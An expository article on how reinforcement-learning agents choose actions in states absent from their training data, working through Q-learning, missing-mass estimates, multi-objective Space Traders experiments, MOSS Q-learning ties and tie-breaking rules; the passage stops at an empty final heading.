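# How reinforcement-learning agents act in states their training data never covered

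## States, value estimates and gaps in an agent's data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical feedback on the results of its actions. Researchers have used it to play backgammon and Go and to control robots. The agent learns from a record of situations that it or an earlier controller has been through. That record is rarely complete, so the agent may eventually have to act in a situation that is not in it. Its choice there depends on how it formed its value estimates.

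### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building from the mail room to the front desk. At every step it is in some state, meaning the situation in which it must choose an action. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a robot's sensor readings and a patient's vital signs as examples of states. Here the state is the robot's location, which is one of four places (mail room, corridor, lobby, courtyard). A trip ends when the robot reaches the desk.

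The robot has three actions: go ahead, turn left and wait. Going ahead takes it from the mail room to the corridor, then to the lobby, then to the desk. Turning left in the mail room or the corridor takes it through a side door into the courtyard. From the courtyard, going ahead takes it to the lobby, and turning left takes it down a flight of steps.

After each action, the robot receives a numerical reward. The reward is −1 for an ordinary move or a wait, +10 for the move that reaches the desk, and −20 for the steps, which end the trip. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. With a discount rate of 0.9, the direct trip has a return of −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2.

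A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) define the action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state as the expected return from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards. The agent has to estimate these values.

The estimates come from data, and the policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. According to *Learning from the Test* (2026), it can be anything from random exploration or hand-written rules to human experts or previously trained agents. For example, the robot's installer might write a one-line rule, "always go ahead", and log some trips. If the robot must then learn from that log alone, with no further trips, the task is offline reinforcement learning.

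### One update, with numbers

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. All entries start at some arbitrary value, often zero. Each logged step supplies a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, and the algorithm then changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here γ is the discount rate, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the entry moves. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The update adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the next state's action with the highest estimated value, then moves the old estimate part of the way toward that sum.

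Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9. The first trip leaves "go ahead" at −0.5 in the mail room, −0.5 in the corridor and 5 in the lobby. On the second trip the robot again goes ahead from the corridor, receives −1 and arrives in the lobby, where the best entry is now 5. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. The old estimate was −0.5, so the gap is 4, and half of that raises the entry to 1.5. After both trips the table looks like this:

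| State | Go ahead | Turn left | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail room | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lobby | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Courtyard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The courtyard row has not moved, and no number of further trips under the installer's rule will move it. An update changes only the entry for the state and action that occurred, and the log contains no step from the courtyard. With the best play afterwards, the true values there are 8 for going ahead, 6.2 for waiting and −20 for turning left. The three zeros reflect none of this. They are the programmer's starting value, and had the programmer started the table at 5, the row would hold three fives. (The equal scores are what leave the agent with no ground for preferring one action to another.)

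Convergence theory doesn't guarantee accurate value estimates for states an agent has never visited. Sutton and Barto note that averages of observed returns converge to the true action values as the number of visits grows without limit, and Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires that every state-action pair keep receiving updates. When a neural network replaces the table of values, it shares parameters across states, so training on visited states can also change its estimates for unvisited ones.

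### How the robot ends up in the courtyard

An agent can end up outside its training data by chance. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that the starting state may lie outside the data, and that random transitions can carry an agent out of the data even when it takes a familiar action in a familiar state. They also include outside disturbances such as wind or human interference, for example when somebody props the side door open and nudges the robot through it. The building may also change after the logging ends. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) treat this case separately in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, because even the visited states may then no longer behave as the log suggests.

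The agent can also reach states outside its data by itself, through exploration or error. An agent that is still learning will often try a random action now and then, and a robot can misjudge a turn. Even rare errors matter, because one can spoil everything that follows. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain this informally in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* for an agent that copies an expert. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step and H the length of the episode, with up to one point of reward per step. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the agent never recovers, it loses the remaining H − t + 1 points. Summed over t, the expected loss grows roughly with H² as long as mistakes are rare. With ε = 0.001, a 100-step episode loses about 4.9 points on average and a 200-step episode about 18.8, so doubling the length nearly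 quadruples the loss. Never recovering is a worst case, but Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, every learner has some problem on which its loss grows quadratically.

The remaining route is the learned policy itself, which can lead the agent to uncovered states without bad luck or a slip. Learning usually aims to improve on the behaviour policy, and a policy that acts differently visits different states. In the table above, the mail-room entry for "go ahead" is −0.75 and the entries for the two untried actions are 0. A robot that takes the action with the highest entry will therefore either wait or turn left, and turning left puts it in the courtyard on its first move. The entry for "go ahead" is this low because the log contains only two trips. A third would raise it to −0.2 and a fourth to about 1.03, after which the robot would go ahead as the installer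 intended.

Agents also drift outside their data in larger systems. Mao and colleagues plotted the states reached by policies trained on logged data from a simulated running robot. Policies trained with CQL and TD3+BC, two standard offline algorithms designed to discourage untried actions, still tended to reach states outside the data, and some of those states had extremely low value.

### Unvisited states and untried actions

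The table contains two kinds of gap. "Turn left" in the corridor is an untried action in a visited state, because the log covers the corridor but contains no left turn there. The courtyard is an unvisited state. Ni and colleagues define the difference precisely using the behavioural support of a state, which is the set of actions that appear in the data for that state with more than some small frequency. This set contains one of the three actions for the corridor and none for the courtyard.

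The two gaps cause problems at different times. An untried action can corrupt the value estimates during training, because each update takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, including untried ones. This happened on the robot's second trip. When the algorithm updated the mail room, the highest entry for the corridor was the 0 of an action nobody had taken, so the update used that 0. The effect was slight here, but a neural network may assign a large, baseless value to an untried action. Successive updates then spread the error to other states, and the policy learns to prefer the very actions that the network overrates. The courtyard never appears in the log, even as a next state, so no update uses its values, and it causes problems only when the robot is in operation and arrives there.

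Most research on offline learning concerns untried actions. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) says earlier work focused on avoiding them, and Mao and colleagues call the problem of unvisited states underexplored. This neglect is hard to justify. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) compared how offline algorithms improve with more data and found that the policy's generalisation at test time often limited performance, whereas researchers had conventionally blamed value estimates. Unfamiliar states are only part of this generalisation problem, but better value estimates for the logged actions would not fix that part by themselves.

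The term "unvisited" is precise only when states are discrete. If the state is a vector of precise sensor readings, almost every new state is absent from the log, and its distance from the nearest recorded state matters instead. Mao and colleagues, for instance, create unfamiliar states by adding random noise to recorded ones.

### How much is missing

For discrete states, a standard measure of the gap is the missing mass, the total probability of everything a sample failed to include. For an agent, this is the probability that the next state it meets is not in its data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. In *The Missing Mass Problem*, Berend and Kontorovich (2011) give the expected missing mass after t independent draws as the sum of p(1 − p)^t over all states, where p is a state's probability and (1 − p)^t is the chance that all t draws miss it.

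If n states are equally likely, the sum reduces to (1 − 1/n)^t. For 1,000 states and 1,000 draws, the chance that a given state is never drawn is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so about 37 per cent of the probability lies on states missing from the data. With 5,000 draws the figure falls to about 0.7 per cent. Even then, an agent that takes 100 steps, each an independent draw from the same distribution, has a roughly even chance of meeting at least one unseen state.

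Real agents spend more time in some states than in others, which can greatly increase the expected missing mass. Berend and Kontorovich show that once draws modestly outnumber states, the distribution with the highest expected missing mass has one likely state and many equally unlikely ones. Suppose a robot spends four-fifths of its time in one state and divides the rest equally among 999 others. After 5,000 draws, the expected missing mass is about 7 per cent, some eleven times the figure for equally likely states.

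The Good–Turing estimate gives the missing mass of unseen states without requiring their probabilities. It is the number of states seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. In the example with 1,000 draws, about 368 states would be seen exactly once, which gives the correct answer of 37 per cent.

Both the formula and the estimate assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, and an agent's data break that assumption in two ways. Successive states depend on each other, since a robot in the corridor will next be in the lobby. More seriously, the behaviour policy produced the log, but the agent will follow a different policy. Under "always go ahead", the robot's missing mass is zero after a single trip, but if a new policy turns left in the mail room, the next state is certain to be new. Steier describes a coefficient that measures how well the data cover the states a target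 policy visits; when it is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

### More than one objective

So far a reward has been one number, but designers often have several objectives. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue against combining these into one score too early, because engineers then have to guess at trade-offs that the people affected should decide. A single score also hides the reasons for an agent's actions. If a robot hits a vase, the score can show only that swerving would have reduced the value by 3.451 units. A vector reward instead has one number per objective, so action values become vectors too.

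Vectors do not always have an order. One policy Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. If neither policy dominates, choosing between them requires a utility function, a rule that ranks their vectors. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that a dominated policy cannot have higher utility than the one that dominates it if utility rises with each objective.

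Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, use a test problem small enough to work through by hand. A spacecraft makes a delivery and flies home, and on each leg it can take an indirect route (safe and slow), a direct one (quicker, with a 10 per cent chance of failure) or teleport (instant, with a 15 per cent chance of failure). Of the nine possible policies, four are Pareto-dominated. These five remain:

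| Outward leg, return leg | Probability of success | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, indirect | 1.00 | 22 |
| Direct, indirect | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| Teleport, indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Direct, teleport | 0.765 | 5.5 |
| Teleport, teleport | 0.7225 | 0 |

Ding and colleagues look for the policy with the shortest time among those that succeed in at least 88 per cent of missions. That policy is to go out directly and return indirectly. It is not optimal under any weighted sum of the two objectives, because if a unit of success probability is worth w units of time, it beats the all-indirect policy only when w is below 75 and "teleport, indirect" only when w is above 120.

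*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual way to compute a threshold utility. The agent caps the first objective at its threshold, compares the capped values, and goes on to the next objective only if they are equal. With a threshold of 0.88, success rates of 0.90 and 1.00 both count as 0.88, so the agent chooses between them on time. Ding and colleagues stress that a small error in an estimate can push an action across the threshold and reverse the choice. If the agent estimates the winning policy's success rate at 0.87 instead of 0.90, it rejects that policy.

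The delivery robot could use the same rule. Suppose that from the courtyard, going ahead delivers the parcel 95 per cent of the time and takes two moves, waiting first delivers it just as often but takes three, and taking the steps never delivers it and causes a delay equivalent to thirty moves. Going ahead then dominates both alternatives, and the steps are a bad choice however speed is weighed against reliability. But the robot's training data contains no moves from the courtyard, so its table still holds the same pair of zeros for all three actions.

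## How an unvisited state makes every action look equal

The courtyard row in the robot's table holds three equal numbers because the robot never learned anything about the courtyard. A tie can also occur when an agent has good estimates for every action. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022), an honours thesis at Federation University Australia, describes an algorithm that combines its action values with an average over past episodes. When a state is missing from its latest records, the algorithm uses only the average, so the actions tie.

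### The Space Traders task

Ding's test problem is the spacecraft delivery problem, Space Traders, which Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) introduced in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. It has two states, the home planet (A) and the planet that receives the shipment (B), with three actions in each. Every reward is a pair of numbers. One number is 1 when the craft gets home with its payment and 0 at every other step. The other is the time taken, as a negative number so that higher is better. A failure on either leg ends the mission.

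| State | Action | Chance of success | Mean reward (success, time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Indirect | 1.00 | (0, −12) |
| A | Direct | 0.90 | (0, −5.5) |
| A | Teleport | 0.85 | (0, 0) |
| B | Indirect | 1.00 | (1, −10) |
| B | Direct | 0.90 | (0.9, −7.9) |
| B | Teleport | 0.85 | (0.85, 0) |

Individual flights vary around these means. A direct flight out takes 6 units of time if it arrives but only 1 if pirates stop it, for an average of 5.5. With the success threshold at 0.88, the best policy is to fly out directly and back indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average, which gives a mean return of (0.90, −14.5).

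### Why local action values mislead the agent

The 0.88 applies to the average over many missions. Researchers call this criterion scalarised expected return (SER). It averages the reward vectors over episodes, then applies the utility function to the result. Expected scalarised return (ESR) applies the utility function to each episode before averaging. ESR matters to a patient who will have a treatment once, while SER matters to a company that flies thousands of deliveries and can absorb some failures. Under ESR, the spacecraft would have to take the safe route both ways, at 22 units per mission.

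Vamplew and colleagues show why ordinary multi-objective Q-learning has trouble with SER by working through the agent's choices. In state B, the agent compares three ways home. Teleporting succeeds 85 per cent of the time, which is below the threshold. The direct and indirect routes both meet it, and the agent chooses the direct one because it is faster. In state A, given that return leg, the indirect, direct and teleport routes lead to overall success rates of 90, 81 and 76.5 per cent. Only the indirect route meets the threshold, so the agent flies out indirectly and back directly, which takes 19.9 units of time on average. This policy is Pareto-dominated, because flying out directly and back indirectly has the same success rate and takes 14.5.

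The error is in the choice at B. A direct return seems to succeed 90 per cent of the time from there, because the missions that failed on the way out are no longer counted. The success rate for all missions that set out directly is 81 per cent.

### Adding an average over episodes

Ding's remedy is an algorithm with the name MOSS Q-learning, short for multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning. It scores each action by the average outcome over all episodes, including those that never reach the current state:

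U(a) = p(s) [P(s) + Q(s, a)] + [1 − p(s)] E

- U(a) is the score of action a, a vector with one entry per objective. The utility function ranks the actions by these vectors.
- p(s) is the estimated probability that an episode visits state s at all: the number of episodes with at least one visit, divided by the number of episodes.
- P(s) is the average reward that the agent has already collected when it reaches s.
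- Q(s, a) is the usual action value, here a vector.
- E is the average return of the episodes that did not visit s.

The agent stores two averages, one over all episodes and one over the episodes that visited s. It computes E by subtracting p(s) times the second average from the first and dividing the result by 1 − p(s).

With accurate estimates, the formula corrects the error at B. Suppose the agent flies out directly. It reaches B in 90 per cent of episodes, having used 6 units of time, and the other 10 per cent end with a return of (0, −1). The score of an indirect return is then

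0.9 [(0, −6) + (1, −10)] + 0.1 (0, −1) = (0.9, −14.5).

The same sum gives (0.81, −12.61) for a direct return and (0.765, −5.5) for teleporting home. The three results are the true averages of the complete policies. Only the indirect return passes 0.88, and the agent picks it.

### How the tie forms

The original, single-phase version of MOSS gathers its statistics while the agent explores, which distorts p(s). Ding therefore split the learning into two alternating phases. In the data-gathering phase, the agent always takes the action it currently scores highest and records p(s), P(s) and the averages behind E. In the learning phase, it explores, updates the Q-values, and uses the recorded statistics to score actions.

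At the start of each data-gathering phase the agent clears its statistics but keeps its Q-values. A state may therefore have well-trained Q-values from earlier learning phases and no visits in the latest records. An exploratory action or a chance event can still take the agent there during the next learning phase. Then p(s) is 0, and for every action

U(a) = 0 × [P(s) + Q(s, a)] + 1 × E = E.

If the agent has never visited s, E is the average return over all recorded episodes, which is the same vector whatever the agent does next. Ding observes that the agent would then be equally likely to select any action, even a Pareto-dominated one.

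An unvisited state is the limiting case of shrinkage. The smaller the share of episodes that visit a state, the less weight its own values get, and when none do, only the population-level average remains. MOSS keeps a single average across all actions, so every action in an unvisited state looks equal. Keeping a separate average for each action might distinguish them.

Weighting each state by how often the agent reaches it is correct for the long-run average. Vamplew and colleagues illustrate this with a planning problem from Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati (2007), in which a plan must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time at the lowest cost. One branch comes up in a fifth of cases and offers a choice between certain success at a cost of 50 and a 50 per cent chance of success at a cost of 10. The other branch succeeds 75 per cent of the time. The risky option is right because overall success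 is still 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7 and the average cost falls from 35 to 27. The rarer the branch, the less its success rate affects the average. If the agent never reached a state, its actions there couldn't affect the average at all, and rating them all equal would be accurate. Once the agent is in the state, however, the estimate of zero for how often it is reached is plainly wrong, and the agent's choice affects the current episode.

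This kind of exact tie cannot occur in the single-phase version, because the agent counts its arrival before it calculates p(s). On the first visit after 10,000 episodes, p(s) is 0.0001, so a four-unit difference in time between two actions shrinks to 0.0004, which is still enough to rank the better action first.

### What uniform choice would cost

None of the three actions in B is Pareto-dominated, since each faster route home is also riskier. Anyone who looked at B alone might conclude that no choice there could be a clear mistake. The averages for complete policies show otherwise. Suppose the craft flies out directly and then chooses uniformly in B:

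| Return leg after a direct flight out | Success | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| Direct | 0.81 | 12.61 |
| Teleport | 0.765 | 5.5 |
| Uniform choice among the three | 0.825 | 10.87 |

Teleporting out and returning indirectly succeeds 85 per cent of the time and takes 8.5 units, beating the uniform choice on both objectives. The uniform choice also misses the 0.88 threshold. It would perform this badly if the tie recurred at B on every mission, but Ding reports no run in which that happened.

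Randomness alone does not explain the loss. Vamplew and colleagues describe a policy that randomly picks a complete plan at the start of each mission. With probability 0.65 it teleports out and returns indirectly, and with probability 0.35 it takes the indirect route both ways. Its average success rate is 0.9025 and its average time is 13.225, which beats the best non-random policy on both objectives. But those probabilities come from comparing the plans' values, and an agent can't set them that way in a tie because the score no longer contains the values.

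### A floor under the probability

Ding's repair is to replace p(s) in the formula by the larger of p(s) and a small positive number ε. The score becomes

U(a) = max(p(s), ε) [P(s) + Q(s, a)] + [1 − max(p(s), ε)] E.

Any positive floor keeps a dominated action below the action that dominates it. Suppose action a is at least as good as action b on every objective in Q(s, ·) and strictly better on at least one. P(s) and E are the same for both, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

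U(a) − U(b) = max(p(s), ε) [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

Every entry in the last bracket is nonnegative, and at least one is positive. Multiplying by a positive number preserves signs, so U(a) dominates U(b). Any weighted sum of the objectives also ranks the actions the same way under U as under Q, however small ε is. Without the floor, the multiplier is 0 and U(a) equals U(b).

A constructed example shows that a threshold utility offers less protection. In this example, every mission in the latest records succeeds in 22 units of time, so E = (1, −22). The agent enters a state missing from those records, with P = (0, −6) and ε = 0.1. It has four available actions. Three have the same values as the actions in B, and the fourth is a slower version of the indirect route, with value (1, −14).

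| Q(s, a) | Score without a floor | Score with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −10) | (1, −22) | (1, −21.4) |
| (0.9, −7.9) | (1, −22) | (0.99, −21.19) |
| (0.85, 0) | (1, −22) | (0.985, −20.4) |
| (1, −14) | (1, −22) | (1, −21.8) |

The floor breaks the tie, so the dominated action now ranks below the first. But nine-tenths of every score still comes from E, where success is certain, so all four actions pass the 0.88 threshold. The agent takes the fastest, although that action's own success rate is only 0.85. Its success score is 1 − 0.15ε, so the threshold would exclude it only if ε were above 0.8. The choice is sound for the long-run average as long as the state stays rare, but it exposes this particular shipment to a 15 per cent risk of failure when a safe route was available.

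Exact ties can also return. If E changes to (0.85, −8.5) and ε stays at 0.1, the four success scores become 0.865, 0.855, 0.85 and 0.865, all below the threshold. The utility function in Vamplew and colleagues' analysis equals the time score when success is above 0.88 and minus infinity otherwise, so all four actions, including the dominated one, tie at minus infinity. Capping success at 0.88 and comparing the capped values first would avoid this tie, but it would create another when two actions both pass the threshold and take equally long, even if one succeeds more often.

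### Results over twenty runs

Ding ran each method 20 times, with 20,000 episodes per run, and counted the runs that ended on the best policy. An altered version of the task swapped the times for the outward and return legs. The best policy in that version is to fly out indirectly and return directly, which takes 15.5 units at a success rate of 0.90. Flying out directly and returning indirectly has the same success rate but takes 18.7 units.

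| Method | Original task | Altered task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline multi-objective Q-learning | 1 of 20 | not tested |
| Single-phase MOSS | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Two-phase MOSS | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Thirteen of the baseline runs ended on the dominated policy that the hand analysis predicts. Single-phase MOSS fails on the altered task because its statistics are distorted. The best policy for that task always reaches B, so p(B) should be 1, but exploratory flights that fail on the way out lower it. A direct return then scores at most 0.9 × p(B) on success, which is less than 0.88 once p(B) falls below about 0.978.

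The full counts suggest that the two-phase results are not a real improvement on the altered task, because the split between policies hardly changed when the correct answer did. On the original task, 13 runs ended with "direct, indirect" and 6 with "indirect, direct"; on the altered task, the counts were 14 and 6. Ding explains that the statistics come from the agent's current policy, which may not be the best one, so the agent is easily trapped. The arithmetic supports this, because in both versions of the task each policy produces the statistics that keep it in place. If the agent currently flies out directly, p(B) is 0.9 and only an indirect return passes the threshold. If it currently flies out indirectly, p(B) is 1, so a direct return passes and is faster, and with that return only the indirect flight out is acceptable.

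Noisy estimates were a separate source of error, because with a constant learning rate, each lucky or unlucky series of missions still shifts the estimates. When Ding gradually lowered the learning rate during training, single-phase MOSS found the best policy in all 20 runs of the original task, but learned the same wrong policy in all 20 runs of the altered task. The two-phase version still found the best policy in 13 of 20 runs of the original task, which suggests noise was not its main problem.

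None of this measures the effect of the tie or the floor. Ding calls the tie "a potential issue" but does not count how often it occurred, and includes no two-phase run without the floor. Space Traders would also be a poor test, because every action in A reaches B with a probability of at least 0.85. Even five data-gathering episodes under one policy would all miss B less than once in ten thousand attempts.

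The printed pseudocode omits the floor in the learning phase, where p(s) can be zero, and the main listing calculates U with plain p(s). Ding put the floor in a helper routine that the agent calls while gathering data, but that routine counts the current visit before it calculates p(s), so p(s) cannot be zero there. The same part of the main listing that omits the floor also lacks a line in which the agent carries out its action, so the program that produced the results may differ from the pseudocode. The thesis gives no value for ε in the pseudocode or its table of settings.

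### Work since the thesis

Ding and colleagues left the two-phase method out of the journal article based on the thesis, explaining in a footnote that it had not overcome the wider problem with SER. Their most reliable method was to list all nine policies in advance and have the agent commit to one at the start of each mission. It found the best policy in every run when the learning rate fell over time. But the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so ten states with three actions each give 59,049 policies. K-learning, which Vincent proposed in 2024, usually succeeds on the same kind of task by basing each choice on the whole path so far. Ding and colleagues say the memory this takes grows exponentially with the number of states.

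Researchers were still debating in 2026 which criterion an agent should follow. *AETDICE* (2026) covers both SER and ESR in one framework for learning from fixed datasets. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that neither is enough alone, because one decision can matter on several timescales. They give the example of workers who handle toxic substances. A single day's dose, a month's total and the average over years can each do harm in a different way, and an employer has to limit all three. The tie in MOSS fits their argument, because a choice in a state with p(s) = 0 has no weight in the long-run average but may decide the outcome of the current episode.

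Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, identify another way an agent can reach a state its training did not cover. With a non-linear utility, the right action often depends on the rewards received so far, so many agents treat the situation and the running total of rewards together as the state. In their example, an agent always arrives at a certain point in training with a total of either (4, 0) or (0, 4). After training, its reward sensors are no longer available, and a learned model supplies the expected reward instead, which is (2, 2). The agent never had that total at that point during training, so its policy may not carry over, and a table would hold only starting values for the new state.

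### Other routes to a tie

The simplest cause is that every action starts with the same value, as in the robot's courtyard row. In their experiments for *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) started every action at (12, 0, 0), which was better than anything the environment could deliver, to encourage the agent to try them all. Until the agent tries one, all the actions look equally good.

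Exploration bonuses and penalties for unfamiliarity can also produce ties, because they usually depend on how often the agent has tried an action. Two untried actions then receive the same adjustment. The algorithm of Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, steers exploration with an uncertainty score of the form

W(s, a) = min(1, 4H g(n)/n + expected uncertainty at the next step),

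where n is the number of visits to the pair, H is the length of an episode and g is a slowly growing function. As n approaches zero the fraction grows without limit, and the cap sets the score to 1. Every untried action therefore scores exactly 1. The algorithm's optimistic value estimates have a cap too, at H, so untried actions tie there as well.

A cap on the uncertainty score can also make actions look equal after the agent has tried them many times. Qu and colleagues test their algorithm in a grid world with 16 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode. If the printed formula is taken literally and the allowed error probability is 0.1, the score stays at its cap of 1 until an action has had roughly 17,000 visits.

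Default transition probabilities can make all actions look equal to an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. Such an agent estimates the chance of each next state as the share of past visits that led there. With no visits, that share is 0/0, and a programmer may make all next states equally likely by default. In the robot's model, going ahead, turning left and waiting would then lead from the courtyard to the same mix of places. If the default reward is also the same for all three actions, they have equal values.

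Actions can also tie for reasons unrelated to missing data, because with several objectives, different outcomes can have the same utility. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues use a utility equal to twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. The outcomes (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1) both have a utility of 9, so an agent with perfect estimates would still find them tied. The choice between these outcomes makes no difference to the user, but actions with equal scores in an unvisited state may differ in their actual value.

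### How the agent breaks the tie

Equal scores lead to uniform choice only if the agent breaks ties at random or converts scores into probabilities. A softmax rule converts them, giving higher scores higher probabilities and equal scores equal ones. Ding's agents explored with a variant of softmax, which fits the thesis's remark about equal chances. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action needs a separate rule for ties. Many programs take the first action on the list, so the order in which the programmer listed the actions determines the choice.

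For the delivery robot, this order can matter a great deal. Suppose the robot is in the courtyard with three zeros in its table, no longer learns, and goes straight to the desk once it reaches the lobby. Its expected return under different tie-breaking rules would be as follows:

| Rule in the courtyard | What the robot does | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| First on the list, "go ahead" first | Goes to the lobby, then the desk | 8 |
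| First on the list, "turn left" first | Goes down the steps | −20 |
| First on the list, "wait" first | Waits for ever | −10 |
| Random | Each action with probability 1/3 | about −6.2 |

If the robot keeps learning, a fixed tie-breaking rule can lead to unexpected actions. Suppose the actions are listed in the order "go ahead", "turn left", "wait", and the robot takes the last of any tied actions. It waits once, receives −1 and lowers the entry for waiting to −0.5. Going ahead and turning left are still tied at zero, so on its next move the robot turns left, the later of the two, and goes down the steps.

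Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues tested tie-breaking rules in an experiment where the tied actions were equally good. From the starting state, one action led to state B, where the two tied actions gave outcomes worth 9 each. The other led to state C, where the best outcome was (8, −3, −3), worth 7, so the agent should go to B. But if it breaks the tie there at random, it learns the average of the two outcomes, (7, −3, −3), which is worth only 5, and going to C looks better. The researchers trained agents 100 times at each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. Always taking the lower-numbered action produced the wrong policy in 1,493 fewer runs than random tie-breaking did, a difference of almost 30 per cent of all runs. Always taking the higher-numbered action produced it in 1,385 fewer.

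Always choosing the lower-numbered action in a tie did better partly because that action was also the correct one in the starting state. Always choosing the higher-numbered action did nearly as well, even though that action was wrong there, so most of the benefit must have come from consistency. Consistency was safe because both actions in B were equally good. In the courtyard, a robot that always turned left would be just as consistent, but it would go down the steps every time.

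## The case for choosing at random

When an agent cannot tell which action is right, choosing uniformly at random guarantees it a better chance of being right than any other rule. Suppose only one of K actions in a state is right, and an adversary who knows the agent's rule decides which one before the agent chooses. If the agent always picks the same action, the adversary can make that action wrong every time. If it picks at random with unequal probabilities, the adversary can make the least likely action the right one, and that action's probability is below 1/K because the probabilities sum to 1. Uniform choice is right with probability 1/K whatever the adversary does.

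Nobody plots against a delivery robot, but a fixed rule can fail in the same way by accident if the programmer happens to list the actions in an unlucky order. Take 30 unvisited states with three actions each. A robot that always takes the first action on the list could be wrong in all 30. A robot that chooses uniformly is right in 10 of them on average, and its chance of being wrong in all 30 is about one in 190,000. This protection costs nothing if the agent is truly ignorant, because when every action is equally likely to be the right one, every rule is right one time in K. (Random choice also shows an agent that is still learning what its actions do, but that is an argument for exploration.)

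### Copying an expert and guessing elsewhere

The strongest mathematical support for choosing at random comes from a 2020 paper on imitation learning by Rajaraman and colleagues. The learner has to copy an expert from N demonstrations without ever seeing a reward. S is the set of states, |S| is its size, and H is the number of steps in an episode, each worth between 0 and 1 point. The learner's loss is the expert's expected return minus the learner's. The right action in a state may change from one step to the next, so a state counts as visited at step t only if some demonstration passed through it at that step.

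Under Rajaraman and colleagues' MIMIC-EMP rule, an agent in a visited state copies the expert's observed action frequencies. If the expert went ahead on seven of ten recorded visits and turned left on three, the agent goes ahead with probability 0.7 and turns left with probability 0.3. In an unvisited state, it chooses uniformly at random. They prove that the expected loss is at most a constant times |S|H² log(N)/N. They also prove that in the worst case any learner's expected loss is at least another constant times |S|H²/N, so MIMIC-EMP is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

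The |S|/N in these formulas bounds the missing mass. A state that the expert visits with probability p at some step adds p(1 − p)^N to the expected missing mass for that step. This product is largest when p = 1/(N + 1) and never exceeds 4/(9N). Summing over the states gives an expected missing mass of at most 4|S|/(9N) for each step.

The H² arises because a first error can cost the agent all its remaining points. If errors are rare and each step has a chance of about ε of bringing the first one, the expected loss is about

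ε [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2.

With ε of order |S|/N, this is of order |S|H²/N. One factor of H is the number of chances the agent has to make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps a mistake can spoil.

The guarantee proved for MIMIC-EMP would be the same if the agent always took the first action on the list in unvisited states, instead of choosing uniformly at random. The proof compares the agent with an imaginary one that takes the expert's action in every unvisited state. The two behave alike until they first reach such a state. From then on, the proof counts the whole episode as lost, up to H points, even if the agent guesses the expert's action correctly.

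### Why no rule does better in the worst case

Rajaraman and colleagues prove the lower bound with a deliberately harsh problem. It has one common state, many rare states that each come up with probability 1/(N + 1), and a bad state. The expert's action earns 1 point, and the next state is drawn from the common and rare ones. Any other action sends the agent to the bad state, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

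The expert's action in each state, at each step, is a random draw from the K available actions, so a demonstration shows the right action only in the states it visits. In an unvisited state, all K actions remain equally likely given the data, and any rule for choosing among them is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. Since this is the average over all possible experts, every rule has an error probability at least this high for some expert.

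An example shows what uniform choice adds. Let there be 10 rare states, three actions, 9,999 demonstrations and 100 steps. The expected missing mass at each step is about 0.00037, and the losses out of 100 points are as follows:

| Rule in unvisited states | Average over all experts | Worst expert for that rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Always the first action on the list | 1.23 | 1.84 |

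Choosing uniformly at random and always taking the first action on the list are equally good on average. Random choice does better in the worst case, where the expert never uses the first action. With K actions, it lowers the error rate by at most a factor of K/(K − 1), which is 1.5 for three actions but only about 1.02 for fifty.

The lower bound holds even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in every state it visits during training. In this problem, a learner that departs from the expert's action lands in the bad state and learns nothing more in that episode. It learns most by following the expert throughout, which gives it the same data as N demonstrations.

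### What the worst case leaves out

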